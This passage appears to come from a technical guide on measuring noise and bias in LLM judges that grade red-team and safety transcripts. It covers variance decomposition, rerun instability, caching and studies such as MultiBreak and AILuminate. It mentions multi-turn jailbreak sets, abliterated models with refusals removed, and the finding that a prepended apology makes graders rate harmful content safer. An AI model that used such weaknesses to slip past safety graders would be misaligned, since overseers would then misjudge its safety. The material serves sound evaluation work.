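Gautam and colleagues apply a similar rule to the whole evaluation. A SimpleAudit score holds only for a fixed set of scenarios, rubric, questioning model, judge, sampling configuration and number of reruns. If any of these changes, the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. If a red team replaces its grader in March, it can't assume that a difference between its February and April attack success rates reflects a change in the target model.

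The rule allows a comparison of two target models under one configuration. It also allows claims about how much the judge matters, as long as the evaluators isolate the change of judge, for example by re-scoring the same transcripts, as in a noise audit.

Unlike a repeat run in a noise audit, a SimpleAudit rerun produces a new conversation, so the score can change because of the questioning model or the target model as well as the judge. Gautam and colleagues report that scores settle to within about one point out of 100 by ten reruns, but this is too optimistic. They drew one to nine runs from a set of ten and compared their average with the average of all ten, so the gap had to shrink as they included more runs. For safe targets, it fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. If the runs are independent, an average of ten would still typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run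 average.

### Keeping verdicts separate and recording them

Graders need fresh sessions without other verdicts, because an earlier verdict can influence a new one. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a low score. The earlier score was a random number. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Telling the models to disregard the note did not reduce the effect on scores. In a separate test with labels, a wrong earlier label reversed about 10% of the judgements that had been correct.

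Other transcripts in the prompt can also shift a grader's standards. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) deliberately adds a scored example to the prompt to steady the judge's scale. An audit can include such an example if it is the same in every call. Otherwise, differences between examples become another source of variation.

The grader should not see the target model's name. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story elements from 1 to 7. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and those labelled "another language model" about 4.5, whether or not the label was true.

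LLM graders can favour their own text even when names are hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own answers by 1.24 ranking positions with names hidden, and revealing the names changed this by less than 0.1. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference in unlabelled sets after adjusting for quality and judge severity, but their sets contained no text written by the models being compared. Red-team transcripts do contain such text, so the medical result is probably the better guide. The audit should record when a grader and a target model are the same or closely related.

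For every call, the team should log the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, the time, the raw reply and the extracted verdict. Anand also logged an identifier for each reply, and so discovered that the service was returning cached responses instead of new ones.

The log should include failed calls too. Some of Anand's judges returned empty replies because he had allowed them too few words to finish reasoning, which silently removed them from the panel. Failure rates can vary widely between models. Kapetanovic and colleagues had to exclude 27% of the matched sets of scores from their smallest model and none from GPT-4.1. A grader may also refuse to process the most harmful transcripts, so counting a failed call as "harmless", or dropping it without comment, could distort the results for the transcripts that matter most. Usami and colleagues set aside any judge with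 more than 1% invalid replies.

### A design with 4,800 calls

Suppose a team has 200 transcripts, four graders based on different models, two prompts with the same definition of harm, and three runs of each combination. The audit then needs 200 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 4,800 calls. Since a prompt is part of a grader, there are strictly eight graders, but treating model and prompt as separate factors makes it possible to tell their effects apart. With one run of each combination, the audit would need only 1,600 calls but could separate fewer kinds of noise:

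| Kind of noise | How it shows up | Separable with one run? |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise from models | Some models are more severe on average | Yes |
| Level noise from prompts | One prompt produces more "harmful" verdicts | Yes |
| Pattern noise from models | A model departs from the others on certain transcripts under both prompts | Yes |
| Pattern noise from prompts | A prompt changes verdicts on certain transcripts across models | Yes |
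| Pattern noise from one model-prompt pair | One of the eight graders departs on certain transcripts | No |
| Occasion noise | The same grader changes its verdict on the same transcript | No |

With one run, an audit cannot distinguish the last two kinds of noise. If one model calls a transcript harmful under one prompt and all seven other graders call it harmless, the odd verdict could be a lasting quirk of that grader or an accident of sampling. Two more runs help to tell which, so Anand used three. With only one prompt and one run, the audit could not have separated any of the pattern noise from occasion noise, as with the NeurIPS reviewers' scores.

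Three runs can measure average occasion noise across 200 transcripts, but they can't settle every individual case. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that 28% of its questions needed at least 15 runs for 90% fidelity because their verdicts were so unstable.

A smaller version runs all eight graders once on the 200 transcripts and twice more on a random 50 of them. That takes 1,600 + 800 = 2,400 calls and still separates all six kinds of noise, though it measures the last two less precisely.

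Making more calls does not make up for having few models. The 4,800 calls give a precise average for each model, but the estimate of how much acceptable models differ in severity is still based on only four averages. If those averages were a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between models would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. For an estimated standard deviation of 5 percentage points in attack success rate, the interval would be about 3 to 19 points.

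## Separating severity differences, case-by-case differences and chance

A crossed audit with repeat runs produces a table with a row for each transcript, a column for each grader and several scores in each cell. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, splits the variation in such a table into its sources. It treats every score as a sum of five terms:

score = mean + transcript + grader + transcript-by-grader + rerun error

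The mean is the average of all the scores. The transcript term is how far the graders' average score for this transcript lies above or below the mean. The grader term is one grader's severity, measured as how far its average over all transcripts lies from the mean. The transcript-by-grader term is what this grader consistently adds or subtracts on this transcript. The rerun error changes from one call to the next.

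Level noise is the variance of the grader terms, pattern noise the variance of the transcript-by-grader terms, and occasion noise the variance of the rerun errors. If the terms are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

variance of a score = transcript variance + level noise + pattern noise + occasion noise

Transcript variance reflects real differences in how harmful the transcripts are, so it is not noise. But it also includes any mistakes that all the graders share, as does the quality term in the NeurIPS model.

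### A worked example

Three graders score four transcripts for severity on a scale from 0 to 10, twice each:

| Transcript | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 6, 6 | 7, 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 6, 6 | 9, 9 | 6, 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 7, 7 | 9, 9 | 7, 9 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

We can use the averages to split any score into parts. Grader B's 9 on transcript 3 is 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0. The mean is 6, the transcript is one point worse than average, B is one point harsher than average, B adds a further point on this transcript, and chance adds nothing. In the same order, grader A's first score on transcript 2 is 6 + 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = 4.

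To estimate the variances, the team first calculates a mean square for each source. It squares the deviations due to that source, adds them up over all 24 scores, and divides by the degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that can vary freely. The graders' deviations, for example, are −1, 1 and 0, and each applies to eight scores, so the sum of squares is 8 × (1 + 1 + 0) = 16. The three deviations must add up to zero, so only two can vary freely, and the mean square is 16/2 = 8.

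| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 84 | 3 | 28 | occasion + 2 × pattern + 6 × transcript |
| Graders | 16 | 2 | 8 | occasion + 2 × pattern + 8 × level |
| Transcript-by-grader | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | occasion + 2 × pattern |
| Reruns | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | occasion |

The last column gives what each mean square would equal on average if the model were true. The multipliers count the scores behind each deviation: two for each cell, six for each transcript and eight for each grader. The textbook chapter Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* calls the next step the method of moments. It sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variances, which is easiest from the bottom up:

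- occasion noise = 0.33
- pattern noise = (1.33 − 0.33) / 2 = 0.50
- level noise = (8 − 1.33) / 8 = 0.83

Total noise is 1.67, of which level noise makes up 50%, pattern noise 30% and occasion noise 20%. The transcript variance is (28 − 1.33) / 6 = 4.44, so noise accounts for 27% of all the variation in scores.

The graders' averages of 5, 7 and 6 have a variance of 1, which is more than the 0.83 due to differences in severity. Each average rests on only four transcripts and eight scores, so the averages would differ somewhat even if the graders were equally severe. Pattern noise (0.50/4) and occasion noise (0.33/8) contribute the extra 0.17, which is why they are subtracted.

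Level noise is the largest component here and the easiest to remove, since the team can subtract each grader's severity from its scores. This doesn't show whether A is too lenient or B too harsh, and it doesn't remove the pattern noise. B scores transcript 3 three points above transcript 2, while C scores it one point below, so the two graders will still rank these transcripts in opposite orders after any adjustment for severity.

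### Problems with the estimates

If the team had made only the first run, the transcript-by-grader mean square would be 0.86, which would estimate pattern and occasion noise combined (0.50 + 0.33). Saved replies have the same effect, and Anand's provider at first returned them for 99.8% of repeat calls. In the example, saved replies would make occasion noise appear to be zero and pattern noise 0.86, so the graders would look perfectly consistent from run to run and more idiosyncratic than they are.

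The subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate. *CyclicJudge* (2026), which estimates variances from mean squares in a similar way, follows the usual convention of replacing negative estimates with zero. Such a zero means that the variance is too small to detect against the remaining noise, though there may still be some.

Real audits have missing cells because some calls fail. Mean squares work best on complete tables, where they give the same estimates as restricted maximum likelihood, the method that most statistical software uses for models of this kind. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial based on simulated ratings, recommends using that software for incomplete tables. In its simulation, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no variance by more than 0.001. This result does not apply to refusals, because a grader that refuses to read the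 most harmful transcripts does not leave gaps at random.

Kishore's example also shows that an estimate of level noise from a few graders can be imprecise. With three models and 7,200 ratings, the estimated variance in severity between models is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval for rerun error is much narrower, from 0.104 to 0.112.

The model also treats the gap between 2 and 3 as equal to the gap between 8 and 9. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even steps. It is less defensible when many scores sit at the top or bottom of the scale, as B's 9s nearly do. A harsh grader that has reached the top of the scale can't score the worst transcripts any higher, so its severity seems to shrink on those transcripts, and the model counts the change as pattern noise.

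Finally, the shares depend on which quality the graders score. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same texts on several qualities. Differences between texts explained 74% of the variation in scores for sentiment, about the same as in the worked example, but only 34.4% on average across all qualities. A team that scores deception, sycophancy and harm should therefore run the calculation separately for each.

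### Yes-or-no verdicts

The same model works for labels coded as 1 or 0. Each cell then has a probability p that the grader will call the transcript harmful on any one run. Level and pattern noise describe how p differs between graders. Occasion noise is the variance of the label across repeated runs, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and zero when the grader always gives the same verdict.

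Many cells have almost no occasion noise and a few have a lot, and the overall figure is the average across cells. With two runs per cell, this average equals half the share of cells in which the verdicts differ. If 8% of cells contain one "harmful" and one "harmless" verdict, occasion noise is 0.04.

Severity is harder to define for labels, because the split between level noise and pattern noise depends on the scale. Suppose grader A flags a borderline transcript 50% of the time and grader B flags it 75% of the time, while on a mild transcript A's rate is 1% and B's is 3%. In percentage points, the gap is 25 on the borderline transcript and 2 on the mild one, so part of the difference between the graders counts as pattern noise. But statisticians often measure probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale both gaps are about 1.1, so B is harsher than A by a constant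 amount and the difference is all level noise.

Both descriptions are correct. An attack success rate is an average of ones and zeros, so the probability scale is the natural choice for calculating how much the rate would change with another grader. The log-odds scale is better for describing the graders themselves, because a constant difference in severity stays the same size when the mix of clear and borderline transcripts changes. An audit report should state which scale it uses.

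### Safety ratings in AILuminate

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a larger version of this model to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons. Four target models responded to 36 of its prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories. Removing three refusals left 141 items. Three graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled each item safe or unsafe eight times under every combination of five grading prompt wordings and three temperature settings, which control how random a model's word choices are. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

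Item-by-grader differences (pattern noise) were the largest source of variation, at 43.9% of total variance. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The graders mostly agreed on the overall safety rate of 94% but disagreed about which items were unsafe. They were unanimous on most items and split on a small group of borderline cases, where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

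No single grader was responsible. When Messing left out each of the three in turn, the item-by-grader share stayed between 33% and 45%.

These are shares of the variance of individual verdicts. The shares for an average over many items can differ considerably, because averaging shrinks some kinds of noise and not others. Suppose one grader from the worked example scores 100 transcripts once each. Its severity affects every score in the same direction, so level noise remains 0.83. The other variances shrink by a factor of 100, to 0.044 for transcripts, 0.005 for pattern noise and 0.003 for occasion noise. Level noise now makes up 94% of the total and occasion noise 0.4%.

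Rerun noise still matters to anyone who acts on a single verdict. If a grader is equally likely to call one of the 141 items safe or unsafe, a flip in that verdict changes the benchmark average by only 0.7 percentage points. But the flip may decide whether the team investigates the one transcript in which the target model gave working instructions for a weapon. In Messing's data, the unexplained variance, which includes rerun noise, ranged across hazard categories from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes.

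Because so few items were unsafe, the results depend heavily on the choice of scale, and the item-by-grader share rises from 44% to 87% on the log-odds scale. Messing warns against applying the exact percentages to data with a different rate of unsafe items, though the ranking of the sources stayed the same.

The disagreement persisted with stronger graders. When Messing repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the item-by-grader share was 60.6%, compared with 23.8% for the original three in the same check. This doesn't prove that the newer models disagree more often, because a share can also rise when the other sources of variation shrink, but it counts against the idea that the disagreement came from including a weak grader. The five prompts probably understate the effect of wording, because a language model wrote them as paraphrases and people might have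 varied the wording more.

### Target, auditor and judge in SimpleAudit

Messing's items were fixed texts. In SimpleAudit, the conversation changes from run to run, so Gautam and colleagues examined three sources of variation: the target model, the auditor that questions it and the judge that grades the result. Their targets were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and in an "abliterated" form with its tendency to refuse removed. They report a partial eta-squared, a measure of effect size, of 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

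The three figures add up to 1.05, which is possible because they are not shares of a single total. Partial eta-squared compares each source only with the variation that the model leaves unexplained:

partial eta-squared = sum of squares for the source / (sum of squares for the source + unexplained sum of squares)

In the worked example, a model with only transcripts and graders would leave a variance of 8 + 4 = 12 unexplained. The figure would be 84/(84 + 12) = 0.88 for transcripts and 16/(16 + 12) = 0.57 for graders, even though level noise is only 14% of score variance. SimpleAudit's 0.25 for the judge therefore does not mean that the judge causes a quarter of the variation.

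The ranking is more informative. The target came first, as it should in a safety test, though including abliterated models guaranteed some large differences between targets. When Gautam and colleagues analysed only the normal models, the target still came first, at 0.86, but the auditor (0.73) and judge (0.69) were much closer behind.

SimpleAudit's scores were stable over ten reruns. Abliterated targets settled fastest, coming within 2 points of their ten-run average after three runs, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. This stability is evidence only about chance, because rerunning the same judge averages out its occasion noise but doesn't change its severity or quirks. In Kishore's simulated ratings, repeat runs of the same model and prompt agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single rating was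 only 0.74 once other models and prompts counted as sources of error.

SimpleAudit's reruns also mix random variation between conversations with random variation between verdicts on the same conversation. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) separated the two by generating three responses to each question and grading each response three times. Measured in standard deviations, scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between responses to the same question as between gradings of the same response. If SimpleAudit's conversations behave similarly, most of its rerun variation comes from the target and auditor, and we can learn little about the judge from its stability curve.

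### Does severity cancel when two targets are compared?

Gautam and colleagues argue that the judge matters less than its figure of 0.25 suggests, because SimpleAudit is meant to compare targets. If a judge takes 10 points off every target's score, the difference between two targets stays the same. They add that the capable judges in their study usually differed by no more than one severity step and rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. They say they did not measure how much of the judge's effect comes from shifting all targets' scores equally.

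Subtracting a grader's average score for one target from its average for another does remove the grader's general severity, but not its reactions to particular transcripts. In the worked example, suppose transcripts 1 and 2 come from one target and transcripts 3 and 4 from another. Grader A's averages for the two targets are 3.5 and 6.5, grader B's are 5 and 9, and grader C's are 5 and 7. Because the graders react differently to particular transcripts, the difference between the targets is 3 points for A, 4 for B and 2 for C.

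With two transcripts per target, those reactions could be due to which transcripts were sampled. Such chance effects average out over hundreds of transcripts, but a grader's consistent reaction to a target remains, for instance if it always treats one model's habitual disclaimers as refusals. Anand calls this the system-by-judge term and shows that adding benchmark items doesn't remove it from the comparison, which limits how reliable a single grader can be.

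SimpleAudit's analysis can't detect this term, because its model includes the target, the auditor and the judge but no combination of them. If a judge reacts differently to a particular target, the effect is counted as unexplained variation. A difference of one severity step can also be large, because SimpleAudit spreads five severity levels over 100 points, which makes each step worth 25 points on a scenario. If a second judge marked one target a step lower on 9 of 36 scenarios and left the other target's marks alone, the gap between the two targets' overall scores would change by 6.25 points. In the study's comparison of two models for the Norwegian public sector, the larger version of Borealis led the matching version of Gemma by 6.0 points under a single judge.

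One of the study's results suggests that judges may differ by more than a constant shift in scores. Gautam and colleagues calculated the probability that a randomly picked run of a normal target would outscore a randomly picked run of its abliterated version. A constant shift cannot change that probability. For the smallest target, questioned by the largest local auditor, it was 0.89 with the medium-sized judge and 1.00 with the largest. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals overlap, with ten runs of each version, and because more occasion noise in a judge would also lower the probability.

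Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, provide a clearer test. MultiBreak is a set of 10,389 attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Two graders, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, gave these attack success rates for five targets:

| Target | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.5% | 43.9% | 29.6 |
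| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 42.9% | 32.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 48.8% | 9.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.0% | 59.3% | 8.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 54.7% | 58.6% | −3.9 |

If the graders differed only in severity, the gap would be about the same in every row. It is about 30 points for the first two targets, so the choice of grader barely affects a comparison between them. For Gemini, the gap is close to zero and has the opposite sign. The DeepSeek model is 18.8 points more vulnerable than Gemini when graded by Qwen3Guard, but 14.7 points less vulnerable when graded by gpt-oss-safeguard. The two graders rank eight of the ten pairs of targets in opposite orders.

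The mean-square method estimates both parts of this disagreement, giving a standard deviation of about 10 points for the graders' general severity and about 11 for their reactions to particular targets. More than half of the variance between the graders would therefore remain when targets are compared. The estimated variance between targets is negative, so it is set to zero, and these two graders together provide no evidence that any target is more vulnerable than another. With only two graders, all of these estimates are rough. With more than 10,000 attacks, however, the sampling error for each rate is only about half a point, which is too small to explain the disagreement.

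Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm, and that part would not be noise. The pattern also appears with another pair of graders. Song and colleagues found success rates of 83.3% for the DeepSeek model and 74.8% for GPT-4.1-mini when Llama Guard was the grader, but 26.6% and 80.4% when GPT-4o-mini was.

How much level noise matters therefore depends on the claim. Kishore distinguishes relative error, which affects the order of the rated items, from absolute error, which also includes general severity. If a model can be released only when its attack success rate is below 5%, the claim that it meets this limit is absolute, so a harsh grader can block a model that a lenient one would pass. A claim that one model is safer than another is relative, and only target-specific differences and chance can overturn it. A team can check for target-specific differences by having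 a second grader score the same transcripts from both models and calculating the gap between the models separately for each grader.

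## Testing whether a grader repeats its own verdict

Occasion noise in an LLM grader comes from the software and hardware that run the model, because a language model doesn't get tired like a human judge and starts every new session from the same state. Measuring this noise takes repeat runs, which evaluators often skip or don't report. Among the papers Anand audited that use an LLM judge to compare AI systems, only about 20% stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

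### Sampling, rounding and version changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random. The temperature, T, divides the scores before the conversion:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

If a grader has to choose between "harmful" and "harmless", only the difference between the two scores matters. The table gives the probability of "harmful" when its score is ahead by 1 or by 0.1:

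| Temperature | Ahead by 1 | Ahead by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 55% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 73% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Verdicts change less often at low temperatures. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of LLMs that grade programming homework, OpenAI models graded the work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature zero, gave 65.2% of the students the same total score every time. GPT-5, which doesn't accept a temperature below 1, did so for 13.0%. The two models differ in other ways too, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

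Random variation affects averages less than individual scores. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge score responses for sycophancy at three temperatures. The variation between repeated scores of the same response grew about tenfold, but the correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. The responses covered seven levels, from strongly sycophantic to the opposite, so many of them were easy to tell apart, unlike transcripts close to the threshold for harm.

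At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random choice, but the scores can still differ slightly between runs. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The order of additions on a server can depend on its hardware and on how many other requests it is processing, which customers can't control.

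Such small differences matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But a grader may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before its verdict, and one changed word near the start can lead to a different argument. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

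Graders can also change their verdicts when rerun at temperature zero. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two responses was safer, using 2,303 pairs. Between runs, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% and GPT-4o changed 3.1%. The other eight changed between 0% and 1.6%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant attribute the changes partly to the way servers group incoming requests, but add that a changed verdict may only mean that the grader judged the two responses about equally safe. The changes mostly cancelled out, and the win rates each grader gave the compared models moved by no more than one percentage point.

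A provider may also replace a model without changing its name. The new version is a new rater, but a team that doesn't know about the replacement will count the difference as occasion noise. The team can sometimes detect a replacement from the pattern of changes, because many verdicts switch at the same point and stay switched, while random flips are scattered across runs. Requesting a specific dated version, if the provider offers one, reduces this risk. Only 38.8% of the papers in Anand's audit specified the judge's version.

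### Tamba's test of a government evaluation tool

The Japan AI Safety Institute publishes software for testing the safety of LLM systems. The software has been free and open source since September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026), so anyone who uses the code also inherits its settings. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that the code called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, the number that fixes a sequence of random choices. The provider then applied its default temperature of 1.0 without warning.

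Items near the boundary between pass and fail received different verdicts in identical runs. Over 20 runs, disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, so its verdict was no more repeatable than a coin toss. A developer who ran the evaluation only once would not have seen this disagreement.

Tamba then checked whether setting the temperature to zero would make the verdicts consistent. The test used 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Temperature zero reduced the number of flips, but one or two of the seven borderline items still received inconsistent verdicts. This happened even when Tamba restricted the model to the highest-scoring token at each step. Random sampling can't explain the remaining flips, so the most likely cause is rounding differences between server runs.

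Seven borderline items can't show how often verdicts flip in a whole evaluation. If 10% of a red team's transcripts were equally borderline, and two in seven of those had unstable verdicts at temperature zero, about 3% of all transcripts would have unstable verdicts. The effect on the attack success rate would probably be small, but people are most likely to argue about the verdicts on those transcripts.

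Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so the fix isn't available for these newer models. Tamba recommends that evaluation tools report how much the grader's verdicts vary on the same input, alongside the scores.

The share of items that flip at least once depends on the number of runs, so figures from different studies are hard to compare. Suppose a grader calls a transcript harmful 5% of the time. The chance of seeing both verdicts is 9.5% with two runs, 23% with five and 64% with twenty, although the grader is equally noisy each time. By contrast, the share of pairs of runs that disagree averages 9.5% however many runs there are, and half of it is the occasion noise defined earlier.

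### When a repeat call returns an old answer

At first, nearly all of Anand's repeat calls returned saved replies from a gateway, a service that forwards requests to model providers. Some gateways store each reply and return it when an identical request arrives. This saves money but ruins a repeat test, because the grader reads the transcript only once.

A repeated one-word verdict isn't evidence that the second reply is a copy of the first, since a good grader should often answer "harmful" twice. A long explanation repeated exactly, including the punctuation, is more suspicious, especially at temperature 1. The reply identifiers that Anand logged are a more reliable check.

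Switching off reply caching makes the grader write a new reply each time it gets the same prompt. Adding a random number to each prompt would also force a new reply, but the grader would then read a slightly different prompt each time. Prompt caching is harmless here because it only saves the work of processing the prompt, and the model still writes a new reply.

### Regrading a fixed transcript

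Rerunning a whole attack, as SimpleAudit does, mixes the target model's variation with the grader's. The variance of the verdicts on one attack has two parts:

total variance = variance between responses + average variance between verdicts on the same response

Suppose a target gives a vague response to an attack 70% of the time and a detailed one 30% of the time. The grader calls the vague response harmful on 10% of runs and the detailed one on 80%. If a team reruns both the target and the grader many times, 31% of verdicts are "harmful", so the total variance is 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.214. The grader's part is 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.9) + 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.111, or 52% of the total. The other 0.103 comes from variation in the target's responses. These reruns reveal only the 31%, so the team has to save the responses and grade each one several times to separate the two parts.

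*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) shows how much the target model can contribute to variation in verdicts. Four small open models answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the target model, 18–28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of these flips were only between neighbouring labels, so the average across models fell from 24.9% with three labels to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

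An average of 7.8% of prompts flipped across the five seeds when the target's temperature was zero, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. The increase comes from the targets, because the judge's settings stayed the same. The 7.8% is harder to interpret because small numerical differences can change a target's response even under greedy decoding, and the judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0.

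To isolate the judge, Larsen looked at prompts for which a target gave exactly the same response under all five seeds at temperature zero. Any difference between those labels must come from the judge:

| Target model | Prompts with five identical responses | Prompts among these with mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 643 | 1 (0.2%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 154 | 9 (5.8%) |

Qwen had 81 flips at temperature zero, and the judge alone caused at least nine of them. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 prompts as on those with five identical responses, it would have given mixed labels to about 51, more than half of the 81. By the same calculation, the judge would account for only one or two of Llama's roughly 45 flips. Neither estimate is reliable, because the identical responses may be easier or harder to grade than the rest. But the difference between the two models shows that a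 grader's occasion noise depends on what it is grading, so a team can't measure it on one target and assume the same figure for another.

Larsen also kept only the responses on which Haiku and a second judge agreed. The flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, but Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge noise. The filter keeps any errors the two judges share, and it may remove borderline responses that really did differ from the target's other answers.

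### Rewording the response

A second test shows whether a grader is sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, which exact repeats can't do. It changes the wording, spelling or layout of the response while keeping its meaning, so the right verdict stays the same.

The Judge Reliability Harness, a free tool from the research organisation RAND, automates such tests. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, used it on four graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They selected ten responses from each of several benchmarks. One model rewrote the responses and another checked the results. The table gives the average share of correct verdicts on HarmBench and on FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety:

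| Change to the response | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated as it was) | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing or indentation (three versions) | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Meaning reversed | 63.3% | 50.0% |

These figures measure correctness as well as consistency. A grader that made the same mistake on every run would score badly in the first row despite being perfectly stable, so that row works best as a baseline for the others. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes lower scores more than paraphrasing does. That holds for HarmBench, where layout changes reduced the score by 6.5 to 18 points and paraphrasing didn't reduce it. But on FORTRESS, paraphrasing reduced it by 26 points and layout changes by at most 11. With so few responses, neither pattern is reliable. A grader that gets 7 out of 10 right has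 a 95% confidence interval from about 35% to 93%.

The last row tests edits that make a harmful response harmless. A grader that calls everything harmful will never change its verdict after a paraphrase, but it will fail this test. Dev and colleagues also edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each contained a violation. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 in this test, caught 11, and the other three graders caught 14 each.

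Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested wording on a much larger set. They copied each response and added only an apology and a refusal to the start of the copy. Since the harmful content was the same, the graders should have rated the two versions equally safe, but nine of the 11 graders rated the apologetic version safer. For GPT-4 Turbo, the apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. For Command R, the loss rate was higher by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

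The effect was smaller but still substantial when the graders compared responses from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses shifted its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order of the two responses shifted it by up to 29. Making responses longer without changing their meaning shifted the win rate by less than 2.5 points, although many people assume that LLM judges prefer long answers. Some target models apologise before giving harmful instructions, so a grader that favours apologies would make those models look safer than they are.

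In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how typos affect the verdicts of four LLM judges. The judges read 3,822 responses to questions that invited a stereotype about one of two people, and decided whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither. Adding typos to about 30% of the words changed 1.2% of Gemma 4 12B's verdicts, 1.7% of GPT-5.4's, 4.0% of Qwen3 8B's and 10.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The three open models used greedy decoding, so their changes came from the typos. GPT-5.4 ran on its provider's servers, so its figure may include ordinary variation between runs.

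Most of the changes were from "neither" to one of the two people. Llama made that switch 240 times and the opposite switch only twice. It had originally answered "neither" for 55% of the responses, so unequal opportunities to switch can't explain the imbalance. For GPT-5.4 the counts were 30 and 24, which is consistent with no preferred direction. The study concerns social bias, so it doesn't show that typos make graders see more harm in red-team transcripts.

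### Occasion noise or a bias towards wording

A flip after rewording may be occasion noise, or it may reflect a lasting sensitivity to the wording. Running each version several times can separate them. Suppose a grader calls the original harmful with probability p and the reworded version harmful with probability q. The wording effect is then the disagreement between the two versions minus the average disagreement between repeat runs of the same version:

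[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

Suppose a grader gives a particular verdict with probability p = 0.9 on the original and q = 0.6 on the reworded version. Single verdicts on the two versions will disagree 42% of the time. Repeat runs disagree 18% of the time on the original and 48% on the reworded version, an average of 33%. The remaining 9 percentage points, equal to (0.9 − 0.6)², are the effect of the wording. A team that compared only single verdicts would wrongly attribute the full 42% to the wording.

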